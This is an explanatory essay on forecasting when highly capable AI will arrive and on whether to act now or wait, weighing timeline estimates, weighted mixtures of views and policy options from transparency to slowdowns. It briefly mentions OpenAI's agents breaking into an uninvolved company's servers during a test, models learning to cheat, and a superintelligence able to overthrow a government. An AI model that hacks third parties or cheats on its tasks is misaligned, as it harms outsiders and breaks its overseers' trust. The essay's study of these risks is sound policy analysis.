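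A forecaster who follows the evidence should sometimes move a date later and sometimes earlier, so moving it one way and then back is not a fault in itself. But a result that had such a low probability under a model is a reason to doubt the model, the result or both. One of the team's new methods kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That median depends on the model's rarest futures, where nobody has been able to test the model. Simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of them extrapolated Anthropic's figures or its employees' estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

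Later in November, OpenAI published richer data about its own research. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main public one. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research. Or its acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks, in which case part of the latest revision was a mistake.

### The range in late 2026

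The shortest prominent forecast comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who was speaking for himself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that he gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Mother Jones calls such short forecasts outliers, even within the small community of people who worry most about AI. People in that community read the same reports and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

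Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

METR's study was part of the reason, but he emphasizes mathematics more. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Toby Ord has pointed out that AI shows little sign of asking deep new questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that AI companies need this less than mathematicians do. The companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and a persistent system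 can find many of those by combining known ideas and testing them.

That argument depends on how easily AI can check its own research, and testing some training methods takes large, expensive experiments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied to a reader who complained that AI at work was nothing like Patel's description. He said he had spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they learn poorly. So his change of mind is about AI research in particular, and is weaker evidence about other jobs.

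Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for a self-sustaining loop on a fixed supply of chips is too weak. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives slightly more than 50%, and both men agree that the gap isn't huge. Erdil, a well-known sceptic, used to argue publicly that full automation would take several decades, but his median is now 2040, only 14 years away.

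Others expect a longer wait. The expert panel gave 2050, and over half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, whose timing nobody can predict. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have often been stunningly accurate, but thinks data from real work should now replace their projections.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2025 that AGI is not a useful milestone, because no single level of capability would suddenly transform the economy. Economic change also depends on how fast people adopt the technology. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of economic change based on capability alone. Their argument is less of a problem for forecasts of narrow milestones, since people can check whether a model completes eight-hour tasks without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

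### Combining views that disagree

A reader who can't decide which of these people is right can give each view a weight, multiply each view's probability by its weight and add the results. All the views must refer to the same milestone, such as AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people. The figures here are invented.

| View | Weight | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
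|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 90% | 98% |
| Middling | 0.4 | 35% | 70% |
| Slow | 0.3 | 5% | 15% |

For ten years the sum is

0.3 × 90% + 0.4 × 35% + 0.3 × 5% = 27% + 14% + 1.5% = 42.5%

For twenty years, the total is 29.4% + 28% + 4.5% = 61.9%. This reader should therefore put the chance of arrival at about 42% within ten years and 62% within twenty, with a median roughly 14 years away. The decimals are only for checking the sums. The next table keeps the same three views but changes their weights.

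| Weights: fast, middling, slow | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 59.5% | 78.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 42.5% | 61.9% |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 37.5% | 67.3% |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 25.5% | 45.3% |
| 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 14% | 31.5% |

The fast view supplies 27 of the 42.5 percentage points in the ten-year figure. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the slow view to the fast view adds 8.5 points. To get the ten-year chance below 10%, a reader would have to give the fast view a weight of less than 6%, even if all the rest went to the slow view. Given AI forecasting's mixed record, it is hard to justify so much confidence that Kokotajlo and Patel are wrong. It is equally hard to justify ignoring the slow view, since Simon's forecast failed.

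The total also depends on the probability each view assigns. If the fast view gave only a 60% chance within ten years, the original total would fall from 42.5% to 33.5%. Alexander's default rule for how long trends last could replace one of the invented views, but it predicts when growth will end rather than when AI will reach a milestone.

The weights in a mixture can also change as time passes. Suppose the milestone has not arrived after ten years. The chance of that was only 10% under the fast view, 65% under the middling view and 95% under the slow view. Multiplying these by the original weights gives 3%, 26% and 28.5%, for a total of 57.5%. Dividing each by the total gives new weights of about 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The reader would have almost abandoned the fast view, but would still put the chance of arrival in the following ten years at 34%.

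### Whether the numbers are only guesses

Someone might object that this arithmetic just presents guesses as calculation, since the weights have no basis. Even serious models depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project's model had 33 parameters when METR examined it in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing only the parameter that controls whether the time horizon's doubling speeds up could move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's much simpler model, with eight parameters, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032, but that date could still be wrong.

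The objection works against anyone who confidently names an exact year. But some forecasts are still better than others, and people can measure this by scoring them once the results are in. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave about an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only about 30%. AI has now solved one, so the 81% forecast scores 0.04 and the 30% forecast scores 0.49. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25. One question is weak evidence of skill, but scores over hundreds of questions can separate good forecasters from bad ones.

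A prediction can be scored only if it is clear. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions every year, and Lee notes that of last year's ten, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. The latest edition predicts "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so in a year's time the prediction's supporters and critics could both claim they were right.

Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem either. A university that admits students to a seven-year course in medical imaging is betting that people will still do much of that work when those students graduate, and one that closes the course because of AI is betting that they won't. Each decision makes sense only for some probabilities, even if the university's governors never mention one.

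This reply shows that people can't avoid relying on some estimate, but not that any particular estimate is accurate. The estimate also doesn't have to be a single figure. The governors could say that the chance within ten years is between a quarter and three-fifths, as most of the weights in the table imply, and then check whether they would make the same decision at both ends.

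## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Someone who thinks there is about a 40% chance that far more capable AI will arrive within ten years still has to decide whether to act now or wait. Waiting has advantages. People who start later will know more about the systems they are trying to make safe, and money they don't spend now can earn interest or pay for something else.

### The case for waiting

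Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known comparison. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, but nobody can do anything useful about that today. Ng thought any similar trouble with AI was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively.

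Andrew Ng's argument for waiting was partly about when the problem would arise and partly about how little anyone knew about solving it. Early work on a real problem can be worthless when nobody can tell a good solution from a bad one. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng noted that AI still got nearly all its value from examples that people had labelled by hand, and that no one could predict the next breakthrough. That was a fair reason to wait at the time. But today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and researchers can watch a model learn to cheat and then test remedies on it. Productive work is now possible, at least on systems that resemble the present ones.

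The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that AI will probably develop like earlier technologies. Competing suppliers will sell systems of similar ability, those systems will improve gradually, and people will deal with most problems as they appear. If an AI system that schedules taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the taxi firm would quickly notice and replace it. A system that ran a firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but people already know how to guard against coups by human managers and generals, and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. Engineers have usually needed to know a system in detail before they could control it, so Hanson would rather invest the money for studying AI risk now and buy more analysis with it later.

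This works best when most of the damage falls on the owner. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of a company that had no part in their test. Insurance can pay for damaged servers, but not for a catastrophe that costs more than the insurer owns. Hanson also asks why early work on control would be valuable if AI isn't going to improve in sudden leaps. One answer is that gradual change can still outpace preparation. If a river is rising a few centimetres an hour, a town that needs a year to build a flood wall has to start long before the water reaches the street.

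Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and argue that most benefits and harms come with adoption, which is slow. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and clear gains in productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

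They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This helped it identify sepsis in the test data, but the clue came too late to help a real patient. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators have good reason to move slowly.

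This is the best of the three arguments for waiting because it doesn't require AI progress to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so a chart of lengthening time horizons doesn't refute their argument.

But some dangers don't depend on adoption. The July attack, for example, happened during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of changing an organisation. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, adds that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one.

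The two want governments to start some measures early and wait on others. They want public money to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They call this *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want to put off drastic restrictions on AI companies.

### Why an early start may be necessary

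In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell replied to Ng that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If a large asteroid were on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. Russell also thought Ng's comparison was wrong. Companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, which he likened to moving humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

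Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but nobody can do the same for AI, so the asteroid comparison makes the case look easier than it is. Russell's point about timing still holds without certainty. He adds that neglecting safety can also deprive people of a technology's benefits. From 1991 to 2010, for example, the world added nuclear power capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident.

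In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described another reason to start early. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

The internet is a good example, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts its history. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In the 1970s, researchers warned that the operating systems of the day were very hard to secure. In 1988, a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that he meant only to count the machines on the network. The program copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within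 a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and by the time the network was commercial, it was too late to rebuild its foundations.

Early rules can go wrong too, which is the other half of the dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible, and the internet would have been less secure if the restrictions had lasted. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, which suits someone who is worried about AI but unsure what form the danger will take.

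In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would get no clear warning to spare them much of this guesswork. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He expected no event to let people act on AI without looking foolish, and thought that even the inventors might not see it coming. As an example, he cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it.

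The events of 2026 only partly support Yudkowsky. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so safety work could keep up. So some of the people with the strongest commercial reasons to ignore a warning did respond, but they still disagree about how much to slow down, as Yudkowsky expected.

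A warning is also useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If someone took July 2026 as the signal to start, a two-year project would finish in mid-2028 and a ten-year project in mid-2036.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose safeguards take ten years to prepare, and the AI they are meant for has a 42% chance of arriving within ten years and a 62% chance of arriving within twenty. If work starts now, there is a 58% chance that the safeguards are ready in time. If it starts in ten years, the chance is 38%. The difference of 20 percentage points is the chance that the AI arrives in the second decade, when the safeguards would be ready only if work starts now.

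But early work may prove useless, as Ng and Hanson feared, because people may prepare for the wrong kind of system. Let *u* be the chance of that, and assume for now that late work is always useful and that nobody gets a second try. Starting now is better if

58% × (1 − *u*) > 38%

Acting now and waiting give the same chance of being ready when *u*, the probability that early work is useless, is 34%. Above that, waiting gives a better chance. This break-even point depends heavily on when AI is likely to arrive. The table repeats the calculation for the fast, middling and slow views whose weighted average gave the 42% and 62%.

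| View of arrival | Ready in time if work starts now | Ready in time if work starts in ten years | Break-even chance that early work is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (90%, then 98%) | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| Middling (35%, then 70%) | 65% | 30% | 54% |
| Slow (5%, then 15%) | 95% | 85% | 11% |
| Average of the three | 58% | 38% | 34% |

Hanson's advice makes good sense on the slow view. Someone with that view should start a single ten-year attempt now only if the work is at least 89% likely to prove useful, and few people could claim that about research on machines that don't yet exist. On the fast view, a ten-year project usually fails no matter when it begins, so a quicker, cruder project might be better.

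A 2022 post, *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, argues that AI is unlikely to threaten human existence for 10 to 20 years, so most people in AI safety have time to build institutions and train newcomers. If the danger were close, researchers would have to gamble on methods that might work within a few years, and anyone who needed a decade to become useful would have less reason to join the field.

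One reader replied that the choice should depend on a plan's chance of success as well as the likely date. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the danger is close, but even the best quick plan would then work only 2% of the time. The quick plan's overall chance of helping is 1.4%. A slow plan that works 20% of the time in the other 30% of cases has a 6% chance, so it is the better choice even for someone who thinks it will probably be too late.

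The assumption that nobody gets a second try is too harsh on early work. If people find out after ten years that they prepared for the wrong thing, they can begin again and be no worse prepared than if they had waited. The chance of being ready in time is then

58% × (1 − *u*) + 38% × *u*

With *u* at 50%, this is 48%, 10 percentage points better than waiting. It never falls below the 38% from waiting, so the choice depends on whether the early attempt is worth the resources it takes.

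Suppose the attempt costs $1 billion, and that if the AI arrives before the safeguards are ready, there is a one in five chance of a $100 billion loss that the safeguards would have prevented. Raising the chance that they are ready in time by ten percentage points is then worth 10% × 20% × $100 billion, or $2 billion. Hanson would point out that the $1 billion could have been earning interest. At 5% a year above inflation, it would grow to $1.63 billion in ten years, so the early attempt is still worth more than waiting, but not by much. It would be worth less if *u* were above about 59%, or if the chance of the loss were one in ten.

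These figures are invented, and they leave out the money that a successful early attempt would save later. They also assume that a government pays for the whole attempt at once. In practice it could spend a small part of the money first, find out whether the work is making progress, and stop if it isn't. That makes an early start more attractive than the calculation suggests, particularly for someone who thinks *u* is high.

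### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Some critics suspect that arguments like this can justify anything. If human extinction counts as a loss of trillions of future lives, even a one in a billion chance of preventing it seems to outweigh any ordinary benefit. Bostrom described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth taking.

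The objection succeeds against anyone who does reason this way, because it is easy to imagine a tiny chance of vast harm on either side. For example, a ban on some kind of AI research might have a tiny chance of preventing the discovery that would have saved humanity from a plague. Since nobody can estimate either chance, people can use this reasoning to justify the ban or oppose it, depending on which harm they think of first.

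But the case for an early start doesn't depend on such numbers. The calculation above involved no extinction, and its smallest probability was one in ten. If a reader gives far more capable AI a 42% chance of arriving within ten years, and only a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe if it does arrive, the risk within ten years is still about 2%. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about the same chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They took more measurements, which all but ruled out an impact.

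Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid YR4 to define a *speculative risk*, one whose true probability may be zero and which further research could resolve. They think catastrophic misalignment is such a risk and nuclear war isn't, because no amount of observation will tell us whether a nuclear war is going to happen. They are right that this makes burdensome restrictions harder to justify before the research is done. But it also makes the research more valuable, since astronomers would have learned nothing about YR4 if they had waited without observing it.

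### Whether distant risks distract from present ones

Ng also complained that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that the hype was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs. Other critics have said the same about bias, surveillance and fraud. If people can worry about only so much, each newspaper story about a machine takeover might leave them less concerned about a program that unfairly rejects job applicants.

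Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how much various risks worried them.

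The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The sample was large enough that the experiments should have detected any sizeable drop in concern about immediate harms, so they are good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide.

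These survey results are weaker evidence about governments and research funders, who do have fixed budgets. A parliamentary committee that spends its only free week on superintelligence can't spend it on job losses. Ng was talking about policymakers, and drafting a budget is very different from reading a few headlines in a survey. The conflict is smallest for measures that help with both kinds of risk. Repairing a hospital's security flaws, for instance, protects it from criminals now and from AI agents later. But a grant for studying the goals of superintelligent machines does little for someone who has just lost a job.

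### From watching to slowing down

Someone can have enough reason to monitor AI closely but far too little to halt its development, because more drastic responses require stronger beliefs. People often overlook this when they treat whether to be concerned about AI as a yes-or-no question.

Watching requires the fewest assumptions, only that AI might become dangerous and that better information would change what people do. Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report discusses what an international panel of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". Acting on weak evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprepared. The report mainly recommends policies that produce evidence. Companies would publish information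 about their safety practices and tests, outside researchers would get legal protection for examining models, and employees could report dangers without losing their jobs. The report also suggests a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

The history of tobacco shows why a law may be needed to make companies share their evidence. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed the uncertainty. The first warning American regulators required, in 1966, was a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Bommasani and colleagues argue that a government can't wait for evidence if the people who have it are free to keep it to themselves, though they are careful not to accuse AI companies of doing what cigarette makers did. Narayanan and Kapoor also support greater transparency, and say that it reduces risk whichever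 view of AI is right. They complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures like this, which both sides want.

Funding research requires a somewhat stronger belief, that there is something useful to learn now and that learning it will take time. Someone who puts *u* at 50% could believe this, and a person who accepts the slow view could still fund a small programme to test whether larger ones would be worthwhile.

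Rules that take effect at a set threshold require more assumptions. Their supporters have to believe that some measurable sign will appear before the danger does, and that the rule will still make sense when it applies. These rules are attractive because legislators can settle them early, while companies bear most of the cost only if their systems reach the threshold. But choosing what to measure is difficult. Measured by training compute, GPT-5 would have ranked below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect, and advise governments to keep the power to replace the measure as well as change the threshold value.

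Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such powers would keep growing. Capable models soon become widely available, so a government trying to contain a dangerous ability might next have to license companies and restrict models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such powers to say in advance where they would stop, which is a reasonable condition for any threshold rule.

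The case for slowing development requires the most assumptions. A person has to believe that the danger is fairly close, that safeguards won't otherwise be ready, that people would use the extra time well, and that less careful rivals wouldn't take the lead. They also have to believe that the added safety is worth delaying new medicines and other benefits.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the delay would grow if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose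 15.9% that day, which suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors, though they may have been reacting to something else.

Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop the research that makes later models better, so this will probably delay dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, although the forecasters think this is slightly too low.

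A *waiting period* does more, because for a set time it stops a company from using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a period of 14 days. The forecasters estimate that if it kept this up throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay AI that can do all AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. With the arrival dates assumed earlier, five extra months would raise the chance of finishing a ten-year preparation in time by only one or two percentage points.

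The AI Futures Project wants much more, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. A ten-year preparation that began now would finish in late 2036, well before then. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree partly because Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, while Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small without a pause.

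People who can't decide whether to act now or wait could still prepare for a slowdown without starting one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI research. A government that wanted to slow AI in 2030 would need a way to check that other countries were doing the same, and it would have to start developing one before then.
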